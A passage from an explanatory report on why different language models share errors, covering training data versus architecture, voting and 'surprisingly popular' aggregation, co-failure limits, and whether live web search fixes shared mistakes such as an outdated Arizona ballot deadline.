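- the setting lighthouse, which alone appeared in 51.2% of the stories

The 88.3% figure overstates how similar the models are, because two stories can each contain one of the words without sharing any of them. Gemini preferred the name Elias, GPT preferred Mara and OLMo preferred Elara. Lighthouses were more widely shared across the models than these names. Claude rarely used any of the three names, but it titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

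To find the source, Hamilton and Mimno counted the words in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the training data for OLMo 3, which its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes. These are some of the rates per million words:

| Word | AI stories | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
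| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Elias appears about 900 times as often in the AI stories as in the novels. Amateur fiction doesn't explain this either, since only 50 of 272,600 stories by people on Reddit mention an Elias. The names are more common in the post-training data, but still far rarer than in the models' stories.

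Within the post-training data, the words were most common in the later stages. At least one of them appeared in 3% of the stories used to teach the model to follow instructions, 8% of those in the preference data (pairs of answers with the better one marked), and 11% of those in the final stage of reinforcement learning. Across all of post-training, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the words.

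So a habit that several models share need not reflect what is common in the web corpus. The source of this one is less certain. Hamilton and Mimno think that all current models probably learned from similar preference data, but they could examine only OLMo's. They also don't know why such a small share of the training stories dominates the output. Many of the other stories contained copyrighted characters or adult content, and they suggest that post-training steers models away from those and towards the harmless lighthouse keeper. Researchers could test part of this by repeating OLMo 3's post-training without the 3,053 stories and checking whether Elias and the lighthouse still appear.

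## Do shared errors come from shared data or from shared model design?

Both contribute, but the evidence for shared data is stronger. Researchers have changed a model's training text and seen particular errors appear. Several teams have trained models of different designs on the same text, but they mostly report accuracy, which doesn't show whether the models gave the same wrong answers.

The cause matters to an agent choosing an advisor. An advisor with a different design might avoid the agent's error if the error comes from the agent's design, but will probably share it if the error comes from web text that both were trained on.

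### What would settle the question

Two experiments would mostly answer this question. Researchers would train models of one design on different corpora, then train models of different designs on one corpus. In each experiment, they would ask all the models the same questions and measure how much the wrong answers overlap beyond chance. Suppose two models with the same design and corpus, but different random starting points, have an error correlation of 0.5. If the correlation fell to 0.1 when only the corpus changed and to 0.45 when only the design changed, the corpus would be the main cause.

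Outsiders can't run either experiment on commercial models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 may differ in data, design and post-training, and only their makers could retrain them while holding one of these fixed. Companies often keep even basic details secret. Kim and colleagues lacked consistent information about size and architecture for the Helm models, many of which are proprietary.

### Five possible causes

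"Design" covers several things, so there are at least five candidates:

- the corpus, with its falsehoods, gaps and skews
- the training objective, which is to predict the next token
- the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens before the model processes it
- the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that turns tokens into a prediction
- post-training, for which companies may use similar instructions, grading methods and AI-written examples

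Most chatbots use an architecture called a transformer, which relies on attention, an operation that lets each prediction draw directly on any earlier token. Recurrent models instead compress the text so far into a fixed-size summary, which they update with every token. Mamba is a well-known recurrent model, and hybrid models combine the two methods.

Shared data and shared model design can also produce errors together. The pretraining objective leads a model to learn myths from its corpus, and the contents of the corpus determine which ones. Nearly all language models have the same pretraining objective, so comparing them can't show how much the objective contributes to their shared errors.

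### What the leaderboards show

Kim and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes statistically. For pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, they estimated how the rate of matching answers when both models were wrong depended on company, base architecture, size and accuracy. An otherwise typical pair from different companies and with different base architectures matched about 40% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Sharing a company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8.

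A pair with both in common would therefore match about 54% of the time, 41 points above chance. A pair with neither still matches 27 points above chance, or about two-thirds of that excess. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points to a match rate of 60%.

The regression doesn't show that the remaining 40% comes from web data, because it can only measure the effect of things that vary between models. Nearly all of these models are transformers, and two "different" base architectures are usually two versions of the same general design. The 40% therefore includes the effect of whatever all the models have in common, including attention, the objective and much of the corpus, as well as the appeal of some wrong options.

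The 8 points for architecture are not purely an effect of design either. Many models on the leaderboard are adaptations, made by training someone else's model further. Two adaptations of the same base model share its pretraining data as well as its architecture.

### Same design, different text

Two experiments described earlier give the strongest results on either side because they changed only the training text and kept the model design the same. Kandpal and colleagues retrained a model without certain documents, and Churina and colleagues trained models on different shares of false statements. These experiments show that text can cause both gaps in knowledge and false beliefs, but not how much of the overlap in errors between commercial models arises this way.

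### Different designs, similar or identical text

Goel and colleagues measured overlap directly, although they didn't have identical training data. They compared a Mamba model from the Falcon3 family with a Falcon3 transformer and with two transformers from other companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The figures are CAPA scores, where 0 means no more agreement than chance:

| Pair | Base models | After instruction training |
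|---|---|---|
| Same family, different architecture (the two Falcon3 models) | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Different family, same architecture (Falcon3 transformer with Llama or Mistral) | 0.04 or 0.02 | 0.17 or 0.16 |
| Different family and architecture (Falcon3 Mamba with Llama or Mistral) | 0.02 or 0.01 | 0.07 or 0.06 |

Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Among the base models, the two Falcon3 models were the most alike despite their different architectures, which fits this view. But after instruction training, transformers from different companies were more alike than the two Falcon3 models. Goel and colleagues think similar instruction data could explain this. The two Falcon3 models probably had similar instruction data too, though, so architecture may also have played a part.

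All the scores rose after instruction training, which suggests that post-training contributes to shared errors. But part of the rise could reflect greater confidence, because CAPA uses the models' probabilities. Suppose two models always favour the same answer on four-option questions, and that answer is right half the time. If each gives its favourite a probability of 40% and the others 20% each, their CAPA is only 0.04. If each gives its favourite 85% and the others 5% each, CAPA rises to 0.61, although their preferred answers haven't changed. The comparison also includes only one Mamba model in each column, so it can't support a firm conclusion.

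In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) controlled the training text more strictly. They trained 18 small models, six each of the transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures, the last two of which are recurrent. The three types processed the same passages in the same order, with the same tokeniser. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the probabilities they gave to words in ordinary sentences correlated at 0.93 or more, even across architectures.

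The models also learned in similar stages. At first, the probability a model gave a word depended mostly on how common the word was. Later it depended on how often the word followed the previous word, and then on how often it followed longer and longer sequences. Michaelov and colleagues found the same stages in transformers of up to 12 billion parameters trained on two different corpora.

This suggests that models of all three designs would learn a phrase repeated across the web. The evidence about shared errors is still indirect, because much of a 0.93 correlation could come from common words that are easy for any model to predict. Two models could correlate that strongly and still name different authors for the same book.

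*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared wrong answers from Pythia transformers and Mamba models of similar size, trained on the same corpus with the same tokeniser. The two largest models, with 2.8 billion parameters each, answered 200 SimpleQA questions about obscure facts. Each got three right, and both gave false answers to the same 182 questions.

That overlap is no larger than chance would produce. Pythia gave 187 false answers and Mamba gave 195, so if their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 182 questions (187 × 195 / 200). The test was too hard for such small models, so it could not reveal any pattern in their errors. It also recorded only whether both answers were false, not whether they were the same.

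Architecture made a clear difference when Sadi and colleagues put falsehoods in the prompt, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia." The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases, and the matching Mamba model did so in 566. For the 1.4-billion-parameter pair, the counts were 648 for Pythia and 186 for Mamba. The gap remained when the researchers counted only facts both models had answered correctly without the misleading text. However, the prompts began with examples that told the models to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated the falsehood was also following instructions. The result concerns how models handle text in a prompt rather than what they absorb in pretraining.

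The Allen Institute for AI has trained a larger pair on closely matched data. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced attention with a recurrent method in three-quarters of the layers of Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters. After the second stage of training, the hybrid scored 43% on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 37% for Olmo 3. The hybrid therefore got some questions right that Olmo 3 missed, but the scores don't show whether the two models chose the same wrong options on the questions they both missed.

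*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared the transformer's and the hybrid's predictions one token at a time. On average, the hybrid gave the correct next token about 4% more probability than the transformer did for words such as nouns and verbs, and about 2% more for grammatical words such as "the". On long repeated phrases there was almost no difference. These average gaps are small, but larger gaps on individual tokens can cancel out in an average. The hybrid keeps some attention layers, so both models could share errors that attention causes.

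Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on the same web collection. The recurrent models matched or beat the transformers on standard tests of knowledge, but were worse at finding a birth year in a short passage padded with 500 unrelated tokens.

None of the designs could reliably combine two facts without writing out the steps. If a passage said that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the models struggled to complete "Bob was born in the year of". With three possible years, guessing would score 33%. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but mostly lost that advantage when the passage included unrelated text. A weakness shared by all the designs may come from the training objective or the training data. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of this kind of reasoning early in pretraining. Larger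 models, or ones that write out their reasoning, may not have the problem.

These studies don't make the main comparison, between the effects of shared data and shared design, but part of it would be inexpensive. Anyone can download Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, give them the same multiple-choice questions and count the matching wrong answers. Testing a third model with Olmo 3's design but different training data would show whether changing the data makes more difference than changing the design.

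### Agreement when there is no right answer

Models can agree even when a question has no correct answer. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested five models from the Gemma, GPT-oss and Qwen families on 10,000 prompts. Each prompt contained a random 32-character string and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. Several pairs of models agreed more often than they would by chance, with Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35.

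Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected from how often each model chooses each letter. If two models chose all four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean they agreed on about 51% of the strings instead of the 25% expected by chance. A general preference for one letter, like the one Ali found in Llama-3.2-1B, can't explain this extra agreement. The models must have responded similarly to the strings themselves.

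Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rightly conclude that shared factual knowledge can't fully explain the correlated answers. They then attribute the agreement to similar architectures and built-in tendencies, but this doesn't follow, because training text can teach habits as well as facts. All five models had been through post-training, which may have included similar multiple-choice exercises or text written by the same AI models. Quizzes in the pretraining data could also teach such habits.

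Copying might also explain some of the agreement. If all 94 printable characters were equally likely, about three-quarters of the strings would contain a capital A, B, C or D. Two models that tended to repeat a letter from the string would often agree, and either attention or post-training could encourage such repetition. The 0.35 is also the highest score among ten pairs, two of which pair models from the same family.

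Some evidence does favour design. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) measured how far models' token choices are from random. Three transformer families scored almost the same despite different training data, while a Mamba2 model scored about twice as high. Ranking different kinds of text by score also gave nearly the same order for each transformer (correlations of 0.93 to 0.98), but the order for Mamba2 was less similar to theirs (0.58 to 0.72). However, the paper tested only one Mamba2 model, and its training data may also differ from the transformers' data.

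Post-training is the easiest explanation to test. Researchers could repeat the random-string experiment with base models, and if the agreement disappeared, post-training would be the likely cause. Zhou and colleagues' work on invented concepts suggests the agreement might persist, since the two models they checked did about as well before post-training as after it. In that case, researchers could then compare Pythia with Mamba, which share a corpus but not an architecture.

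Mistakes in mathematics also show that models can share an error without having copied the same false statement. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when more than one of the models they tested missed a problem from MATH, a set of competition questions, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Few web pages are likely to state the wrong answer to a particular problem, so the models more probably made the same slip in their working, as students often do.

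### Errors that come from design

Miscounted letters are the best-known example. In 2024, chatbots became notorious for answering that "strawberry" contains two r's. A tokeniser might divide the word into "str", "aw" and "berry" and pass the model a number for each piece. The model doesn't receive the individual letters, so to count them it must have learned how each piece is spelled. Any model with a similar tokeniser faces this difficulty, however accurate its training data is.

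A second example is what Berglund and colleagues in 2023 called the "reversal curse", in which a model can recall a fact in only one direction. GPT-4 could often name a celebrity's parent but was much worse at naming the celebrity when given the parent. Pretraining on "the singer's mother is Jane Smith" teaches a model to produce the mother's name after the singer's, but gives it little practice in the other direction. The corpus contributes too, because people rarely write about a celebrity's mother without mentioning the celebrity first.

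Both examples are old. A current model can avoid the first error by spelling the word out or running a short program. Reasoning is less certain to fix the second, because the model has to think of the right celebrity before it can check the answer. It is unclear how often the models of late 2026 still make these mistakes when they answer immediately.

Models may also share errors because they share an architecture. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of three cups and then swaps the cups many times. Merrill and colleagues explain that transformers can't reliably track long sequences like this in a single pass, while some recurrent designs can. Two transformers that answer without writing out any steps might therefore both lose track of the ball, whatever text they learned from. Writing down the ball's position after each swap avoids the problem.

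The tokeniser can also keep a model from using something it has learned. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models learned from two copies of English with partly separate sets of tokens, as if they were two languages. The score for how well knowledge carried over between the copies was 60% when they shared only the 2% most frequent tokens, and 89% when they shared 64% of tokens. The frequency of the shared tokens also mattered. With 8% of tokens shared, the score was 67% when those tokens covered 69% of the text and 52% when they covered 47%.

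A model may give a wrong answer in Arabic even though its training data contains the right one in English. Models from several companies could share this failure if their tokenisers all keep the two languages largely separate. But real languages also differ in grammar and vocabulary, so the experiment can't show how many errors the tokeniser causes.

Some errors involve both data and design. Models write from left to right, so one false statement can lead to others. Sadi and colleagues studied 111 answers from three assistants in which this seemed to have happened. Replacing the first false statement with the truth reduced the share of answers with later errors from 93% to 48%. Replacing it with a different falsehood reduced it by about as much. When the researchers asked for the original fact on its own, the models were right only twice in 111 attempts. The first errors therefore came mostly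 from missing knowledge, and writing from left to right helped them lead to others.

### Likely causes by type of error

| Shared error | Most likely cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Popular myths | Corpus; post-training affects how often they appear | Strong that false text can cause them; weaker for any particular commercial model |
| Copied nonsense, such as "vegetative electron microscopy" | Corpus | Good for GPT-3; indirect for later models |
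| Missing rare facts | Corpus | Strong for older models, from a retraining experiment |
| Favourite story details, such as the name Elias | Post-training | Moderate; researchers could examine only one model's data |
| The same wrong option in a multiple-choice test | Corpus, design, post-training and tempting options | Strong that it happens; weak on the share due to each cause |
| The same letter after a random string | Unknown | Weak; no test yet separates design from training text |
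| Miscounted letters | Tokeniser | Strong on how it happens; uncertain for current models |
| Facts recalled in one direction | Objective, together with word order in the corpus | Good for 2023 models; uncertain for current ones |
| Knowledge that doesn't carry over between languages | Tokeniser and corpus | Good in a controlled experiment; uncertain for commercial models |
| Losing track of a long series of changes | Architecture | Strong in theory for answers without written steps |
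| Repeating a falsehood from the prompt | Architecture and instructions | Moderate; the matched models were small |

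## Can the truth be recovered when most sources, or all of them, are wrong?

The truth can sometimes be recovered if at least one source or model has the right answer and something distinguishes it from the wrong ones. If none has it, counting votes can't help, and the truth has to come from reasoning or new evidence.

### Errors in the corpus and errors in a group of models

When only a minority of sources are correct, the corpus contains the truth, but wrong statements outnumber it. When all sources are wrong, no text presents the truth as the answer, though a text can still mention the right figure while giving the wrong one as the answer.

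In a group of models, too, a few may be right or none may be, but all the models can be wrong even when some of the passages they learned from are right. Suppose three companies' filters leave the knuckle-cracking myth in 60, 70 and 80 of every 100 relevant passages. If each model gives its most likely answer, all three are wrong, even though at least 20 of every 100 relevant passages were right. If a fourth company's filters leave the myth in only 45 of every 100, its model is right, but the other three outvote it.

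A model can recover the truth even when every source is wrong. If every page that multiplies two particular numbers repeats the same misprint, a model that does the multiplication itself will still get the right answer.

When every model gives the same wrong answer, the truth may still be in their training data, and a more technical question might elicit it. Even when the whole corpus is wrong, a model can get the right answer if it can work it out for itself.

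### The human chromosome count

Human cells normally have 46 chromosomes, the structures that carry genes. A 1940s textbook would have given the number as 48, or 24 pairs, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *That weird time in history when humans had 24 pairs of chromosomes*.

Ferguson-Smith (2015), in *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, describes how researchers came to miscount human chromosomes. Estimates from the late 19th century ranged from 16 to 38, and most researchers favoured 24. In 1912 Hans de Winiwarter counted 47 in the testis and 48 in the ovary, having missed the Y chromosome. Theophilus Painter found the Y chromosome in 1921 and concluded that both sexes had 48, although he noted two years later that he could see only 46 in his clearest cells. By 1956, at least 40 more studies had also reported 48.

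The 40 confirming studies were not independent if they used similar methods and their authors knew what number to expect. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, the studies would count as only about 2.4 independent ones by the formula for effective votes (40 / (1 + 39 × 0.4)).

Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan corrected the human chromosome count to 46 in 1956 with better laboratory methods. They grew cells in culture and used the drug colchicine to collect many cells in the middle of dividing. They spread the chromosomes out with a dilute solution and squashed the cells flat, so that all the chromosomes were in focus at once. Other researchers quickly confirmed the count.

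A model trained on everything published before 1956 would almost certainly have given the number of human chromosomes as 48. The number 46 was in print, but only in a remark about Painter's clearest cells, so the belief was universally wrong in the sense used here. A careful model might have been less confident in 48 because of the different count in those cells, but it could not have determined which number was right.

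Such a model might also have recommended a better method if it had learned from Russian papers, since researchers in Russia were using the dilute solution by 1934, 18 years before anyone in the West. But the method alone might not have been enough to correct the count. Three Western researchers independently discovered it in 1952, and Ferguson-Smith notes that all three still failed to count 46.

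After Tjio and Levan reported in 1956 that humans have 46 chromosomes, not 48, only a minority of sources had the correct count. A model trained in 1957 on those few papers and decades of older textbooks would probably still have output 48.

### Models trained only on old text

Several teams have trained language models on text from before a set date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on English text published between 1700 and 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946.

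A simple test would be to ask each model how many chromosomes a human cell has. TypewriterLM's training text ends before Painter's work, so it might give one of the older estimates, such as 24. Talkie and the later Ranke models should answer 48, if they learned about the subject at all.

These models mostly lack knowledge from after their cut-offs. Luo and colleagues gave several of them descriptions of 2,344 historical events and measured the probability each model assigned to the wording. The models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cut-offs, while Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, assigned about the same probability to descriptions of events from different periods.

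But some modern information gets into the training data, for example in a recent introduction to an old book. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt. It can also give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. If it gave the number of human chromosomes as 46, the most likely explanation would be a leak of this kind.

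Levine and colleagues hope to test whether such models can arrive at discoveries made after their cut-offs. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

So far the results are much more modest. The team gave models trained on pre-1931 text some example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. The few that worked were all single-line programs or small changes to an example. One prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

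This shows that a model can give a correct answer that its corpus doesn't contain, when the prompt and some reasoning supply what is missing. A model might in principle derive general relativity, because Einstein worked largely from physics that was already known. Reasoning alone can't establish that humans have 46 chromosomes, because someone has to count them. A failure by talkie would not prove much about either kind of discovery, because talkie does worse than a matching model trained on the modern web even on questions that would have made sense in 1930.

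### The "surprisingly popular" method

A majority vote gives the wrong answer when only a minority knows the truth. In 2017 Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed the "surprisingly popular" method for such cases. People give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. The method then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues explain it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is more famous. Suppose 80% of people say yes, and predict that 95% of people will say yes. The other 20% know the right answer but realise that most people don't, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is:

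0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

Although 80% answer "yes", the method correctly picks "no" because 20% give that answer, more than the predicted 8%.

The method works here because the people who are wrong overestimate how many others agree with them. If they had predicted 75% instead of 95%, the average prediction would have been 76%. "Yes" would then have been the surprisingly popular answer, and the method would have been wrong.

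Prelec and colleagues proved that the method finds the truth if people answer honestly, their predictions about others are unbiased, and some of them know the right answer. Those who know it must also foresee that most people will get it wrong.

Biologists in 1950 would not have met these conditions for the chromosome count, because none of them knew the answer. If all of them had voted for 48 and predicted that 98% would, 48 would have been surprisingly popular.

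### Voting among language models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried the method on five open-weight models, which ranged from 4 to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 25 times, so pooling them gave up to 125 votes per question. The researchers compared five voting rules:

- the majority answer
- the answer given with the highest confidence
- a vote weighted by confidence
- a vote weighted by how popular the model expected its answer to be
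- the surprisingly popular answer

The yes-or-no questions came from four sets: one each on general facts, common sense and forecasts, plus Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. No rule was consistently better than taking a single answer. On forecasts about events after the models' training data ended, every rule did about as well as tossing a coin.

On Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of what the surprisingly popular signal recommended was right 80% of the time. Reversing an individual model's answers would have worked about as well, at 72–90%, because the models were right only 10–28% of the time on these questions. They probably did worse than guessing because the exam includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which questions should have their answers reversed.

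An appendix to the paper contradicts the main text, stating that the method produced large gains on this exam. The paper's results for single models support the main text, since the method scored only 8–29%.

One likely reason for the failure is that the models predicted one another's votes well, and much better than they judged which answers were right. In the Philadelphia example, the method relies entirely on the 12-point gap between the prediction and the vote. If every model predicts the vote accurately, the gap is close to zero and small random errors decide the result.

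The experiment used only 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 from each of the other sets. With 100 questions, a score is uncertain by roughly 8 to 10 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. For instance, combining 25 answers from GPT-oss-20B raised its score on general facts from 74% to 80%, a gain smaller than that uncertainty.

The results for common sense also look odd and may reflect a scoring error. For three of the four models with published scores, taking a majority of 25 answers lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. This could happen only if the votes were close on many questions. But close votes should often produce a different winner when the models answer again, and the winning answer changed in only 1.5% of cases when the researchers altered the randomness setting.

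The yes-or-no format may matter too, because it puts all the wrong votes on one answer. In this respect it is the least favourable format for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider it the most favourable. Suppose 40% of votes are right. With only two options, the right answer loses by 60% to 40%. If the wrong votes were instead divided equally among three answers, the right answer would win with 40% against 20% for each of the others. An open format would help less if the models converged on one wrong answer, as they often do.

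### A limit on choosing among answers

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that if every model is wrong on a question, any scheme that picks one of their answers will also be wrong. The scheme's accuracy therefore can't exceed 100% minus the co-failure rate, which is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. This limit applies to votes and to routers, which are programs that send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, but not to systems that can write a new answer or look one up.

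Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A scheme that picked a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one would therefore have scored 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model.

Some of the 17 may be grading errors, because a problem with a faulty answer key would count against every model. A programming test is a cleaner check, because Chen kept only problems with a known solution that passed the grader. All 18 models failed the same five of the 63 problems (7.9%).

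For three or more models, the error correlations between pairs don't determine the co-failure rate. Suppose models A, B and C each answer four questions, and compare two possible sets of results:

| Question | Wrong in the first set | Wrong in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both sets, every model gets two questions wrong and every pair shares exactly one error, so all the correlations are zero. But in the first set, each question has at least one model that gets it right, so the best possible score is 100%. In the second, all three models get question 4 wrong, so the best possible score is 75%.

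Chen found a gap like this in practice. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted a co-failure rate of 2.1% on the mathematics problems, less than half the observed rate. This problem doesn't affect a single agent and its advisor, because the two error rates and the correlation are enough to calculate how often both are wrong.

### How the answer format changes the result

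Whether any model in a group answers a question correctly can depend on the question's format. Chen tested models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each of 130 questions in multiple-choice form, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on ten (12.7%) of the 79 questions with a full set of answers.

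The number of questions that all the models failed depends on the grading. Five language models judged the written answers, and the figure of ten uses their majority verdict. The number rises to 19 if every judge had to accept an answer for it to count as correct, and falls to three if one judge's approval was enough.

Guessing explains much of the difference between the formats. If 18 models know nothing and choose at random among four options, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of them will be right, and with 52 models it is almost certain. So on a multiple-choice test, a few models can appear to know the answer when they only guessed it, and no voting rule can reliably pick out a lucky guess.

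This may partly explain why routers gain so little. On a mixture of easier tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect choice among the 15 for each question would have scored 96.7%. On questions held back for testing, a trained router beat the best single model by only about half a point. When Chen asked GPT-5 mini to choose a model for each question, it chose the same one every time.

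### Detecting when the minority is right

Some evidence suggests that software can identify cases where the minority is right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six tests, discussed their answers in two rounds and then voted. The vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those. The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all the questions, so overruling it in exactly those 175 cases would have raised accuracy to 84.3%.

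The researchers trained a small classifier to make that decision from 22 features of the discussion, including whether the minority kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments and how often other models endorsed its reasoning. The classifier overruled the majority correctly 39 times and wrongly nine times, a net gain of 30 questions, or 1.7 percentage points. When GPT-4o read the same discussions and made the decision instead, it made 70 correct changes and 94 wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

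The classifier did best on school mathematics, where it recovered 11 of the 16 correct minority answers and never wrongly overruled the majority. A model that spots an arithmetic mistake can point to the faulty step, which leaves a clear sign in the discussion. On common-sense questions, the classifier recovered only 3 of 54 and wrongly overruled the majority twice.

TruthfulQA is the closest of the six tests to the problem of shared misconceptions. The classifier recovered three of 21 correct minority answers there and made no wrong changes. But perfect decisions would have reached only 72.4%, because the remaining questions had no correct minority answer to switch to.

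The gains may also be somewhat overstated. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each test, using the same results they reported. With one threshold for all six tests, the gain was at most 1.1 points. The classifier also needs examples with known answers to learn from, and these are hard to get for a misconception that nobody has noticed. Eight of the features came from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments, but the classifier still gained 1.4 points without them.

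Choosing the right group of models can also help. Chen found that a vote among three different models of similar accuracy scored 2.7 points higher on average than a vote among three answers from the best single model, on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But when Chen combined models of unequal ability, a majority vote usually did worse than the best model in the group did alone.

### When agreement is a good sign

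Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right. Kohli's nine judges, who answered separately, were right on about 91% of the items where they were unanimous, while their majority vote was right on 72% of all items.

In the discussions that He and colleagues studied, a unanimous answer was apparently about as likely to be right as a two-to-one majority. Their totals imply that the three models were right on about 74% of the questions where they all agreed. One possible reason is that the models had read one another's answers before the final vote, so some may have given up a correct answer to join the others. The two experiments also used different models and questions, so we can't tell from them how much the discussion itself mattered.

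An agent with one advisor can't settle a question by majority vote. If the agent and advisor disagree, the results on school mathematics suggest looking for a specific mistake that one of them has identified and the other can check. If they agree on something like the chromosome count, where every source gives 48, their agreement adds almost nothing to what either model had already learned.

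## Can live web search correct an error that both AIs share?

Search can correct a shared error if an accurate page is online and the model searches, finds the page and accepts its content. This works best for recent facts, because models can often detect that they lack them, and less well for mistakes that models are confident about, because the models may never search to check them.

A shared error, such as an outdated fact or a popular myth, can survive each of the five steps of a web search. The model decides whether to search and writes a query. A search engine ranks the pages. The model then chooses which sources to trust and weighs them against what it learned in training.

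The outdated fact is the deadline for Arizona voters to fix a mail ballot whose signature doesn't match official records. In elections that included a federal office, voters used to have five business days after the election, but a temporary law changed this to five calendar days. For the election on Tuesday 3 November 2026, the correct deadline is 8 November and the old rule gives 10 November, so anyone relying on the old rule could be two days late. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six chatbots about the deadline in English and Spanish, with web search enabled, and five gave the old one (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026).

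Koopman and Zuccon tested models on 50 psychology myths, including the belief that playing classical music to babies makes them more intelligent.

### Deciding to search

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, measured both how often models search and how much it helps. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Many of the facts were obscure as well as recent, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Each question included the option "not enough information". These are the results for the two models that used search most effectively:

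| Model | Web search | Correct | Chose "not enough information" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Off | 36.5% | 49.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | On | 82.5% | 14.0% | 3.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Off | 23.5% | 70.0% | 6.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | On | 83.0% | 15.5% | 1.5% |

Most of the gain came from questions that the models had declined to answer without search. But search also cut the share of wrong answers by about three-quarters. Some of the remaining failures are on faulty questions, such as ones that refer to "the article" without naming it.

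Both models searched on at least 90% of the news questions but on only two of 200 general-knowledge questions. Rarely searching on general-knowledge questions was sensible, since the models got about 99% of them right without search. But a model may also skip the search when it has learned a misconception, such as that classical music makes babies smarter, because it can treat the misconception as general knowledge.

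The wording of the question also affected whether the models searched. When a question included a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", GPT-5 mini searched 98% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 99%. Without a time cue, they searched 82% and 77% of the time. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it got 38 of those 39 right. It often chose "not enough information" when it could have looked up the answer.

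An Arizona voter who asks how long they have to fix a signature may not mention a year. Adding "for the November 2026 election" should make a search more likely, but a question about the myth has no equally natural phrase that would prompt one.

Even with search available, some chatbots in the election audit gave answers without citing sources, probably because they hadn't searched. Only a third of those answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% of all English answers. The comparison is rough because the uncited answers included many in Spanish, and fewer than one in ten of those were complete.

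### Wording the query

A model can build its mistake into its search query. If it searches for "Arizona signature five business days", pages with the old rule will match the query best. A search for "benefits of classical music for baby intelligence" will tend to find pages written on the assumption that there are benefits.

Searching for the opposite of a claim may not help much. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) found that searches for a claim and for its opposite returned many of the same pages. A page that refutes a myth has to mention the myth, so either search can find it.

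Asking a more specific question may help more. Utah asks voters to put four digits of an identification number on their mail ballots, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail mentioned it. A specific question may lead to a narrower search, but an answer to a broad question also has less room for exceptions.

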